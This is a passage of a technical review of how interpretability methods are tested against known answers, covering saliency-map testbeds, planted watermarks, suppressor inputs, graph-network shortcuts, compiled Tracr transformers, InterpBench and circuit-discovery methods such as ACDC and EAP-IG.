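In the two middle rows, an answer key that lists whatever is informative in the data is wrong about the network. Real data can have the same problem. Biologists know many of the short DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to. The position paper *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* reports that interpretability methods often fail to locate these patterns. But a network could predict binding from some other part of the sequence, so a missed pattern alone doesn't show that the method is wrong.

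### Boxes and letters

Kim and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects baseball bats. People expect a saliency map to highlight the bat, but the classifier may rely on a hitter and a glove, and then a correct map would fail a test based on people's expectations. The researchers replaced the baseball scene with black 64 × 64 pixel images that contain up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a big box and a small box. Any of the three can be absent, which gives 12 kinds of image.

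The images were labelled by one of seven rules, and a separate network was trained for each rule. Two rules are simple, such as "1 if there is a big box". The other five combine objects, and one of these gives 1 only if both boxes are present. Under another, if there is a big box, the label is 1 when there is also a small box and 0 when there is not. If there is no big box, the letter decides the label.

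They then tested every network on new images of each kind. Accuracy was at least 90% on every kind and usually close to 100%. Since some kinds differ by only one object, these results show which objects change the prediction, so the answer key is based on the network's behaviour as well as the data.

Kim and colleagues scored each map by the share of its total importance that falls on the relevant objects, and counted more than half as a success. The usual measure keeps only as many of the brightest pixels as the relevant object has and checks whether they overlap with it, so it gives a perfect score even if the relevant object scores 1 per pixel and an irrelevant one 0.8. The new measure also reflects importance on the irrelevant object. In the paper's worked example, 75% falls on the relevant object and 24% on the other.

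Under the simple rules, most methods passed on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and a similar method called DeconvNet did not. Scores fell as more objects appeared, even when the new objects were irrelevant to the rule. Under the complex rules, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached one half on average, and GradCAM and a version of SHAP scored lower. Only a variant of LRP succeeded on every kind of image under any complex rule. Scores dropped in the same way with two larger architectures. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst-case scores were far below one half for every method, even under the simple rules.

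Part of the success under the simple rules probably comes from the black background. As on MNIST, methods that multiply by the input, here integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and most forms of LRP, automatically give black pixels a score of zero. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation don't, and they failed. The background effect can't explain GradCAM's good average, because GradCAM doesn't multiply by the pixel values. But it suggests that some passes are artifacts of the testbed, which would also fit the poor scores on stadium photographs.

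Some of the failures under complex rules are debatable too. One rule uses the letter only when there is no big box. Under this rule, an image with a big box, the letter B and no small box has the label 0, and the answer key lists only the big box as relevant. The simplest function that follows the rule for images without a small box outputs 1 if there is a B and no big box, and 0 otherwise. SHAP adds the objects to an empty image in both orders and averages each object's effect on the output. If the letter comes first, it raises the output to 1, and the box brings it back to 0. If the box comes first, neither object changes the output. The letter therefore scores ½ and the box −½. Only half of the importance falls on the box, so SHAP fails the test, although its scores are correct by its own definition.

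In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 13 of 15 methods did worst on this kind of image. But most gave the letter more importance than the box, which the SHAP calculation doesn't justify.

In a talk about the paper, Kim and colleagues said that a method that fails these tasks will be less effective on real ones, which is the easy-case argument. The drop on stadium photographs supports this argument, at least for more complicated pictures. Their most convincing evidence comes from a practical test of whether any of four networks relies only on the letter. Two do, but integrated gradients highlights nearly every object in every image, so its maps don't show which two. Someone debugging a network would have the same trouble whichever answer key is right.

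### Making the network use the evidence

Nobody can list every combination of features in a photograph, so Kim and colleagues' check doesn't work on natural images. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues planted evidence in photographs by giving dogs and birds different backgrounds, and they took the background to be the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on that dataset and found that it was highly accurate when shown only the animal, only the background, or both, so the background was informative but not necessary.

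Zhou and colleagues solved this by keeping each original label with probability *r* and flipping it otherwise. With *r* = 0.5 the labels are random, so nothing in the original photograph helps to predict them. They then change each image according to its new label, for instance by adding a watermark to all the positive ones. A network that gets 95% of new images right must be using the watermark, because without it the expected accuracy is 50%.

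They also count the place where a watermark is missing as part of the correct answer. If every positive image has a watermark at the top and every negative one has it at the bottom, a network may classify an image as negative because it has no watermark at the top. A map that highlights the top edge of a negative image is then correct, though earlier tests could have marked it wrong.

They trained 100 networks to tell similar bird species apart, each with one of five artifacts: a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. They examined the 70 that were more than 95% accurate. Nearly all the importance should have fallen on the altered region, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would score about 40%. The methods often found a watermark more easily when it was present than when its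 absence was the reason for the prediction. SHAP also found conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones, although people need the most help with the faint ones.

The procedure can also plant evidence that the network only partly needs. If *r* = 0.8, the photograph alone allows at most 80% accuracy and the artifact alone allows 100%. Zhou and colleagues divide the credit between the photograph and the artifact as SHAP would, by averaging over the two orders in which the network could receive them. Accuracy starts at 50%, and the artifact adds 50 points if it comes first and at least 20 if it comes second, so its share is at least 35 of the 50 points, or 70%. Many maps gave the artifact less than that minimum, even SHAP's for some artifacts.

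For text, Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Networks reached over 97% accuracy, so they must have used these articles. Attention weights, which set how much each position contributes to the network's summary of a review, are often used to explain such networks. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

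This result is evidence against treating attention weights as measures of word importance. But the weights could still accurately show which positions the network reads, because the network passes information between neighbouring words before it applies attention. A weight on "beer" may therefore reflect information about the "the" before it.

Rationale models did much better. They have one part that selects words and another that classifies the review from those words alone. They selected the articles almost perfectly, except for one model that kept choosing the first few words. Zhou and colleagues then made the task harder by matching the articles to the label in only one half of each review and choosing the article in the other half at random. The models still selected almost only articles, but they included some uninformative ones and missed some that mattered.

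Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method before using it on a real network, by training a similar network that must use a known artifact and checking whether the method finds the artifact. The result is more likely to carry over to the real network because the two networks can share an architecture and most of their data.

### An input the network needs but that says nothing about the label

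Zhou and colleagues also consider planting features unrelated to the label, such as a white border on random images. They argue that relying on such a feature can only hurt a network's performance. This is true of a random border, but not of every unrelated feature.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with two inputs:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

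In this example, x₁ = *s* + *d* and x₂ = *d*, where *s* is the signal the network should recover and *d* is an unrelated disturbance. For example, x₁ might be the brightness of an object and x₂ the brightness of the wall behind it, which depends only on the lighting. The best weights are (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = *s*. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor.

Suppose *s* is 1 or −1 with equal probability and decides the label, and *d* is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability.

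| Inputs available | Best possible accuracy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ only | 50% | *d* is unrelated to *s* |
| x₁ only | 67% | 3 and −3 give away the label, but 1 and −1 fit both labels |
| x₁ and x₂ | 100% | x₁ − x₂ = s |

Alone, x₂ is useless, but adding it to x₁ raises accuracy from 67% to 100%. If *s* = 1 and *d* = 2, the inputs are 3 and 2. The gradient is (1, −1), and gradient times input gives (3, −2), as do integrated gradients and SHAP with a baseline of zero. If *d* were 200, the scores would be 201 and −200, so a suppressor's score can be arbitrarily large in magnitude.

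All four methods fail against an answer key based on the data, because it lists only x₁, but they pass against one based on the network, which lists both inputs.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, defend the first key, which requires an important feature to have a statistical association with the label. They argue that users often expect a method to find such features, whether they say so or not. A doctor who sees x₂ highlighted, for example, may conclude that it is a sign of the disease. Clark and colleagues also point out that researchers can measure statistical association objectively.

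Haufe and colleagues had described the problem in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings. They proposed scoring each input by how it varies with the output instead of by its weight. In the example, x₁ rises and falls with the output and x₂ has zero covariance with it, so the scores are (1, 0). According to Clark and colleagues, methods based on this idea gave the best explanations when Wilming and colleagues tested linear models on data with suppressors in 2022.

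The argument for the second key is that a method should explain the network the user has. If the sensor for x₂ gets stuck at zero, the network's accuracy falls from 100% to 67%, which an engineer who has the scores (1, 0) would not expect. These scores can also highlight an input that the network ignores. Suppose there is a third input equal to *s*, and a network uses only that input. Its output varies with x₁ exactly as before, so x₁ still gets a score of 1. The same happens with the timestamp when a network uses only the tumour.

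Each key correctly answers a different question, so the choice between them depends on the relevance condition. A scientist studying a disease needs to know which inputs are informative about it, so a high score for x₂ is a failure. An engineer who wants to know what would break the network needs x₂ on the list. A saliency map gives only one number per input, so neither user can tell from it whether an input carries the signal or removes a disturbance.

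### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

Clark and colleagues built four tasks to test these effects on images, with T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. In the linear task, each image has either a T at the top left or an L at the bottom right. In the multiplicative task, the shapes scale the background instead of adding to it. In the third, a shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations. In the fourth, both shapes appear and the label depends on whether they have the same sign (both brighter or both darker than the background). The correct explanation is the set of pixels in the shapes.

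The background was independent noise in each pixel, smoothed noise, or a photograph. In smoothed noise, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the pixels next to a shape act as suppressors. A network can use them to estimate and subtract the background under the shape.

The networks seem to have done this. A linear model was 90% accurate on independent noise when the shape made up 3% of the mixture, and 100% accurate on smoothed noise when the shape made up only 2%. A method that highlights the pixels around the shape may therefore describe the network correctly.

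Clark and colleagues tested 16 methods on three architectures and compared them with model-free baselines, including the Laplace filter, an edge detector. Most methods scored lower on smoothed noise than on independent noise. On smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all of them in both the task with moving shapes and the task with two shapes. This is a serious failure for a user who wants to find informative pixels, because a filter that doesn't use the network does the job better.

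But the filter won partly because of how the testbed was built. Smoothed noise has hardly any sharp changes, so the shapes' edges stand out more than they would against a detailed photograph. Clark and colleagues add that they had to raise the contrast of the moving shapes until the networks reached 80% accuracy, which made the shapes unusually conspicuous. They also accept that a network may use only some of a shape's pixels, and one of their measures, the share of importance inside the shape, doesn't penalise a map for highlighting only those pixels.

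### One watermark and three kinds of training

Researchers can test an interpretability method without an answer key by comparing networks that should have different explanations. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same dataset. In one, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, so it didn't help predict the label. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version had clearly learned to use the watermark. The probability that they ranked a random dog above a random cat was 0.92 on images like those in their training data, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

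Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to test images with and without the watermark. In watermarked images, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance, whichever dataset the network was trained on. Whether the test image contained a watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2–3%.

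People have used such maps to detect shortcuts. In 2019, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the researchers took this as evidence that the classifier relied on it. The watermark was more common in one class. But when Clark and colleagues used LRP with the same settings, it highlighted their own watermark almost as strongly for networks that would not be expected to rely on it. A bright watermark in a map is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

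They conclude that the maps are driven by how much a feature stands out in the test image. When they reversed the colour code so that dark pixels had high values, SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area had without the watermark, although reversing the code did not change the picture.

This conclusion is a little too strong. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.85 on the images where dogs had most of the watermarks, so the watermark affected their predictions and highlighting it wasn't entirely wrong. The networks that saw the watermark equally often on both animals may have learned to subtract it, as in the suppressor example. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the scores, which might have shown that the watermark counted towards "dog" only for the networks with the shortcut.

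### Graph networks with a second rule

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A common testbed for networks that classify graphs attaches a small pattern to a random graph. The pattern decides the label and is recorded as the explanation.

Faber and colleagues objected to this practice in their 2021 paper *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* and built three benchmarks. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the pitfalls. The label may follow from something other than the recorded pattern, and the network may rely on that. A network that predicts poorly may not have learned the pattern. On some datasets, a trivial guess, such as a random node or edge, recovers the recorded answer. A testbed should therefore have only one possible explanation for each label, a network that predicts well, and an answer that trivial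 guesses won't recover.

Good predictions aren't enough to show that a network uses the recorded pattern. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, trained three kinds of network on four such datasets, and the best network of each kind was always 100% accurate. In one dataset, the pattern is either a "house" of five nodes or a ring of five nodes. The house has one more edge than the ring, which raises the average number of connections per node from 2 to 2.08. A network can label every graph correctly by checking this average, without looking for a house. Three of the four datasets had such a shortcut.

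For one network, integrated gradients scored 0.78 when the recorded house was treated as the correct explanation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Fontanesi and colleagues instead treated the nodes with the most connections as correct, the score rose to 1. For another network, integrated gradients scored 1 against the house and 0.41 against the most connected nodes. They concluded that the two networks had learned different rules, and that explanation methods had been receiving low scores for correct explanations.

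The argument is partly circular, because it relies on the explanation methods to find out what the networks had learned. On a dataset whose pattern is a grid, the methods even give conflicting results for one network. Integrated gradients fits the connections key better, while CAM, which adds up each node's contribution to the output, fits the recorded grid better.

Kim and colleagues' approach would avoid the circular reasoning. The researchers could add an edge elsewhere in graphs with a ring, raising the average to 2.08 without creating a house. Only a network that relies on the average, rather than looking for the house, would change its answer. If the first network looked for the house, its score of 0.78 would count against integrated gradients after all.

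## Transformers built to run a known program

Fontanesi and colleagues could not be sure what rule their graph networks had learned, because the networks acquired it through training. Researchers can avoid this problem with compiled transformers, whose weights are generated directly from a program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that produces these networks. A tester can use them to check a circuit discovery method edge by edge, where an edge is a connection between two components.

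### The programming language

The programs are written in RASP, a language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 so that each instruction matches something a transformer layer can do. Every RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. For the input "hello", the built-in variable *tokens* is h, e, l, l, o, and *indices* is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

An elementwise operation changes each value separately, as an MLP layer does. Multiplying *indices* by 3, for example, gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.

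Select and aggregate together move information between positions, as one attention head does. Select decides which positions each position reads, and aggregate averages the values found there. Suppose an input has three positions with the targets 1, 0 and 2, and each position reads every position whose index is below its target. The first position then reads position 0, the second reads nothing, and the third reads positions 0 and 1. If the values are 10, 20 and 30, the result is 10, 0, 15.

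Lindner and colleagues' main example, frac_prevs, computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx" it runs as follows.

| Position | Token | is_x | Positions it reads | Average of is_x there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
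| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2/4 = 1/2 |

### From program to weights

Tracr compiles a program in six steps.

1. It draws the program as a graph that runs from *tokens* and *indices* to the output.
2. It works out which values each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. It translates each operation separately. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, which work as lookup tables when the values are categories, and each select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head.
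4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It builds the residual stream and reserves separate dimensions for each variable, which no other variable may use anywhere in the network.
6. It merges the blocks within each layer and writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled frac_prevs network has a residual stream of 14 numbers per position. Twelve hold the input (the token, its position and a constant), one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. The architecture has to begin with an attention layer, but the program's first step needs an MLP, so the first attention layer does nothing. The first MLP layer writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into is_x. The head in the second attention layer gives equal weight to every position up to and including the current one and writes the averages 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 into frac_prevs. The second MLP layer does nothing. A correct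 circuit contains only the first MLP layer, the second attention layer, and the edges that bring them tokens and positions.

### How compiled networks differ from trained ones

Most of a compiled network's weights and activations are exactly zero. Its variables never share dimensions, whereas trained networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. Tracr also leaves out layer normalization, which most transformers use to rescale the residual stream before each layer. Each of these differences could make a method's pass or failure misleading.

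| Difference | Why a poor method might pass | Why a good method might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Most weights and activations are zero | Idle edges have no effect at all, so almost any threshold removes them | Its settings suit networks in which every component contributes a little |
| Each variable has its own dimensions | Looking at single numbers in the stream is enough to find the variables | It looks for patterns spread over many numbers and finds a variable in only one |
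| No superposition | Changing one variable never disturbs another | It exists to separate overlapping features, as SAEs do, and there are none |
| No layer normalization | Deleting one component leaves the others' contributions as they were | It compares activations by size, and a count of 9 looks more important than an indicator of 1 |

Gradient-based methods also have a problem because the gradient can be zero for a variable that the output depends on. When a variable is a number, Tracr's MLP blocks sort its values into buckets and give each bucket one output, so a small change within a bucket has no effect.

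Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that tools could exploit the tidiness of compiled networks, and that some methods might rely on properties only real networks have. They recommend treating a pass as a "minimum bar" rather than a full validation.

They also compressed the networks to try to make them more realistic. They trained one matrix *W* that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions, applied it wherever a layer reads or writes, and kept all other weights fixed. Training penalized errors in the final output and differences from the original network's output at each layer. The frac_prevs network worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. With 8 dimensions, *W* mostly represented the token "x", is_x and frac_prevs separately, and dropped the tokens a, b and c, which the program doesn't need. It let the position variables overlap, which gave the researchers an example of superposition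 in a network whose variables they knew.

But compression can change the program. Lindner and colleagues compressed a network that sorts numbers, and it sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's. The original stores each token's target position as a category, with one dimension per position, while the compressed network seems to store it as a single number, so the compiler's answer key was no longer exactly right. Compression also leaves idle components in place, including whole layers.

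### Training a network to match a program

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train an ordinary transformer until its parts behave like those of a compiled one. Their method builds on interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022.

An interchange intervention is activation patching from a source input *s* into a run on a base input *b*. Suppose *b* is "xacx", *s* is "axxa", and the experimenter swaps is_x. The program then averages 0, 1, 1, 0 and outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. If the trained network uses its first MLP layer for is_x, the same swap in that layer should give the same output. IIT penalizes any difference:

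IIT loss = Σ over b, s of Loss(IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(L, b, s, Π(V)))

H is the compiled network, L is the network being trained, V is a component of H, and Π(V) is the part of L that has to play V's role. IntInv is the output after the swap.

This loss includes no swaps in the components of L that have no role, so those components can still affect the output. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, the program computes 3x + 2 and the network has three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. The circuit's node computes 3x + 2, and the others compute x and −x. The output is always right, and so is the result of any swap in the circuit's node, so the IIT loss is zero. But if the base input is 1 and the experimenter gives the second node its value for an input of 4, the output changes from 5 to 8. A method that reported this node as important would be right, but it would be marked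 wrong against the answer key.

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a second loss for components without a role:

strictness loss = Σ over b, s of Loss(y_b, IntInv(L, b, s, U))

U is a component outside the circuit, and y_b is the correct output for the base input. Swapping U's activations should not change the output. In the example, the swap gives 8 instead of the correct 5, so training reduces U's effect on the output. A third loss compares the network's ordinary output with the correct one.

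The first version of SIIT swaps one outside component at a time, so it would miss two outside components that act as backups for each other, like the heads in the hydra effect. Gupta and colleagues later changed the procedure to swap a random half or so of the outside components together, but the 16 models in their main evaluation come from the first version.

### InterpBench and its answer key

The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 small transformers, 85 of which follow Tracr programs for tasks such as removing repeated tokens or flagging spam by keywords. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench, a 2024 collection by Thurnherr and Scheurer that language models helped to generate. The remaining transformer follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. That circuit does indirect object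 identification (IOI), such as completing "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with "Ann". Tracr usually needs only one or two heads per layer, but Gupta and colleagues gave the networks up to four so that each network has heads outside the circuit.

Their checks mostly support the answer key. In the 16 main models, swapping a component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs, and usually none. Swapping most components inside the circuit changed the output every time. But in the model that copies its input unchanged, swapping one component of the recorded circuit had no effect, so a method that left it out would lose points for a correct answer.

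The answer key also depends on how the tester disables a component. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping in activations from another input, the typical component outside the circuit changed 75% of outputs in the model that compares opening and closing tokens. The strictness loss allows an outside component to add the same amount on every input, because swapping never changes that amount, whereas zeroing removes it. Gupta and colleagues concede that the recorded circuits may not be entirely correct, but add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

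To test whether the networks are realistic, they compared each with a "natural" transformer trained normally on the same task. For one program, the KL divergence between the weight distribution of an MLP matrix and that of its natural counterpart was 6.87 for the Tracr network and 0.16 for the SIIT network (0 means the distributions are identical). They also ran a circuit discovery method on all three kinds of network at many thresholds and measured accuracy with only the discovered circuit intact. Accuracy on the SIIT networks correlated with accuracy on the natural ones at 0.80 on average, compared with 0.57 for the Tracr networks. These results address the objection about zero weights. They provide little evidence about superposition, since each network does only one small task and has too few features to need it.

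### Four ways to find a circuit

Gupta and colleagues compared four methods, one of them in two versions.

- Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) automates activation patching, working backwards from the output and deleting each edge whose replacement matters less than a set threshold.
- Subnetwork probing (SP) trains a number between 0 and 1 for each component, which blends the component's normal activation with a corrupted one. The training objective rewards small circuits as well as accurate ones, and an edgewise version trains a number for each edge.
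- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of replacing an edge by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the output measure. It scores all edges at once, but the estimate can be far off where the output doesn't respond in a straight line.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) replaces the single gradient with an average over several steps between the original and the corrupted input, as integrated gradients does for images. It takes a few times longer than EAP.

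They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the method ranks a random edge of the true circuit above a random edge outside it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares ACDC with the other methods on the 16 main models. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method.

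| Compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| SP on components | about 0.0004 | 74% |
| SP on edges | 0.03 | 54% |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 91% |
| EAP-IG | 0.10 | 56% |

ACDC clearly beat component-level SP, which an earlier comparison on a handful of tasks had not shown, but the p-value overstates how solid the difference is. With sixteen scores per method and a 74% chance, the test that Gupta and colleagues name would give a p-value of about 0.02, so their figures probably come from a test that compares the methods task by task. That is a sensible choice when every method runs on the same networks.

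The scoring also puts component-level SP at a disadvantage, because Gupta and colleagues count every edge between two selected components as part of its circuit, including edges that the program doesn't use. The edgewise version avoids this problem and came very close to ACDC.

The testbed may have caused EAP's poor result. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in the SIIT networks were very small, perhaps because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right answer. EAP multiplies by the gradient, so it gets little signal from these networks. A language model that is still uncertain about most next tokens may not have this problem. Gupta and colleagues therefore can't rely on their version of the easy-case argument, that a method which fails on InterpBench will not give faithful results on large language models, because the InterpBench networks may be harder for gradient-based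 methods despite being smaller.

### ACDC and the choice of replacement

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* and tested it on two Tracr networks, frac_prevs and one that reverses a list. They also tested it on three circuits that researchers had worked out by hand in trained language models. Two are in GPT-2 Small, the IOI circuit and one that picks a later year to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The third completes Python documentation in a smaller model.

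ACDC can replace an edge's activation with its value on a corrupted input or with zero. Conmy and colleagues tried both and got these AUCs:

| Circuit | Corrupted input | Zero |
|---|---|---|
| frac_prevs (compiled) | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Reversing a list (compiled) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Later year | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.91 |

When ACDC replaced activations with zeros, it recovered both compiled circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. This pass is largely an artifact of the testbed. Idle parts of a compiled network already output zero, so replacing their output with zero changes nothing, and even a tiny threshold removes them. In a trained network, zero can be a value that an activation never takes, and ACDC with zeros scores close to chance on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. Choosing the replacement value by its results on Tracr networks would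 therefore have led to the wrong choice for GPT-2 Small.

ACDC's failures with corrupted inputs are not decisive evidence against it either. The same algorithm scored perfectly when activations were replaced with zeros, so it can find these circuits. Conmy and colleagues had also found a fault in the setup. The corrupted inputs were other lists of the same length, so replacing position information changed nothing, and ACDC missed every edge that carried only positions. They fixed this by scrambling the positions in the corrupted runs too, but they don't trace the cause of the remaining failures.

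The scoring probably exaggerates the failure as well. ACDC returns one circuit per threshold, each giving a point on the ROC curve, and Conmy and colleagues fill the gaps between points as pessimistically as possible. If a method returns a single circuit with half of the true edges and 30% of the others, the area under the curve is 0.35 when drawn their way and 0.60 with straight lines between the points. A score of 0.20 is therefore not clear evidence that ACDC ranks the true edges last.

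The sensitivity to the choice of replacement does carry over to trained networks. In one, that choice moved the IOI score by 0.33, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites later work in which different replacements and metrics each found a different, incomplete part of the IOI circuit. An engineer who runs ACDC with only one replacement can't know how much of the result depends on that choice.

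The hand-made circuits are less reliable answer keys than the compiled ones. Conmy and colleagues warn that researchers probably included unnecessary edges and missed important ones. Gupta and colleagues later measured the components of GPT-2 Small on the IOI task and found that some outside the published circuit matter more than some inside it. The first MLP layer, which the circuit's discoverers hadn't studied, has a very large effect.

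### A known circuit next to real language models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, trained one more InterpBench-style network with a known IOI circuit. They ran the same methods on ordinary language models, where they can't compute an AUC. There they measured faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that a circuit preserves:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

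Here *m* is how strongly the network prefers the right answer over the wrong one, and "empty" is the network with every component replaced. The score is the average distance between *f* and 1 over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. The table shows the IOI results for the known circuit and for two of the language models.

| Method | Known circuit: AUC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small: distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: distance (lower is better) |
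|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Replacing each edge in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Replacing each edge in turn measures what EAP estimates, yet it scored far below EAP on the known circuit and slightly above it on GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that effects measured one edge at a time don't add up when many edges are replaced at once. Too few examples would add noise, but noise alone should move a score towards 0.5, not down to 0.28. Even random scores, which should average 0.5, came out at 0.44. This failure is weak evidence against the method because its cause is unknown and it comes from only one network.

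The pass by information flow routes is equally unhelpful. This method includes an edge if one component's output resembles the next component's input, and it makes no replacements. It scored 0.71 on the known circuit, the same as one version of EAP-IG, but its IOI circuits in the language models Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B were less faithful than random ones.

EAP also does worse than EAP-IG outside the testbeds. On Qwen-2.5, its distance is 0.15, compared with 0.02 or less for both versions of EAP-IG. InterpBench's finding that plain EAP is worse than EAP-IG is therefore probably correct, although the tiny gradients may have exaggerated the gap.

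### Two heads that can replace each other

Conmy and colleagues also built a network by hand to test one specific weakness. It has two heads, which output *x* and *y*, and an MLP that computes

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

The network outputs 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*), where *x* and *y* are the outputs of its two heads. If *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, the output is 1 when either head outputs 1, so the network is an OR gate. In the test, both heads output 1 and the replacement value is 0. ACDC first replaces *x*. The output stays at 1 − ReLU(1 − 0 − 1) = 1, so ACDC deletes that edge. It then replaces *y* as well, and the output falls to 0, so it keeps the second edge. The resulting circuit contains only one of the two heads. Subnetwork probing (SP) also found only one, along with several unnecessary parts.

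A gradient-based method that Conmy and colleagues adapted from network pruning found neither head, because the ReLU is off when both heads output 1, which makes the gradient zero. EAP would score both edges zero for the same reason. EAP-IG with steps between activations avoids this by averaging the gradient along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each head scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the whole change in the output.

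ACDC's failure here shows that it cannot be relied on to find every component that can produce a behaviour, which someone might need in order to switch the behaviour off. The builders wrote the network, so they know that both heads take part and can see that one is missing without using a score. The failure also carries over to trained networks because of the hydra effect. Someone who only wants one set of components that is enough for the behaviour could accept either head.

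Missed edges are also the main error on InterpBench. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares EAP, EAP-IG and a new method on 16 InterpBench networks. For each method, between 72% and 81% of the errors are true edges that it left out. Backup components may explain some of these, but nobody has shown how many.

The opposite error is to find a circuit where none exists. Conmy and colleagues tested for this with a version of the model randomization test. They shuffled the weights of a small language model among its heads, which destroyed its ability to continue repeated sequences, and then used each method to look for a circuit that restores the original behaviour. All the methods did much better on the intact model. But SP and the pruning method, when they used zeros, also found circuits in the shuffled model that partly reproduced the behaviour. This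 is a reason not to use them with zeros, because they could also assemble a circuit in a trained network from parts that normally do something else.

The correct circuit in a real language model is unknown, so an engineer has to choose between candidates by their faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests this practice on InterpBench tasks, running each discovery method from 30 random starting points per task and comparing circuits of equal size from the same method. Faithfulness sometimes ranked the worse circuit above the better one, and the ranking could change with the kind of replacement used to measure it. Choosing by faithfulness on a deployed model can therefore lead an engineer to pick the wrong circuit.

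## Whether the recorded answer is the only right one

If ACDC's one-head circuit for the OR gate is as correct as the recorded two-head circuit, the test breaks the unique-answer condition. Whether the two are equally correct depends on whether an answer has to get right only the network's outputs or also the effects of changing part of the network.

### Two networks that compute XOR

The XOR of two bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is "OR and not AND". Another is to add up two detectors, one for "only the first bit" and one for "only the second". Two small ReLU networks do these things:

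Gate network: n = ReLU(1 − x − y), a = ReLU(x + y − 1), output = 1 − n − a

Detector network: d₁ = ReLU(x − y), d₂ = ReLU(y − x), output = d₁ + d₂

In the gate network, *n* is 1 only when both bits are 0, so 1 − *n* is OR, and *a* is AND.

| Input (x, y) | 1 − n (OR) | a (AND) | Gate output | d₁ | d₂ | Detector output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
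| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

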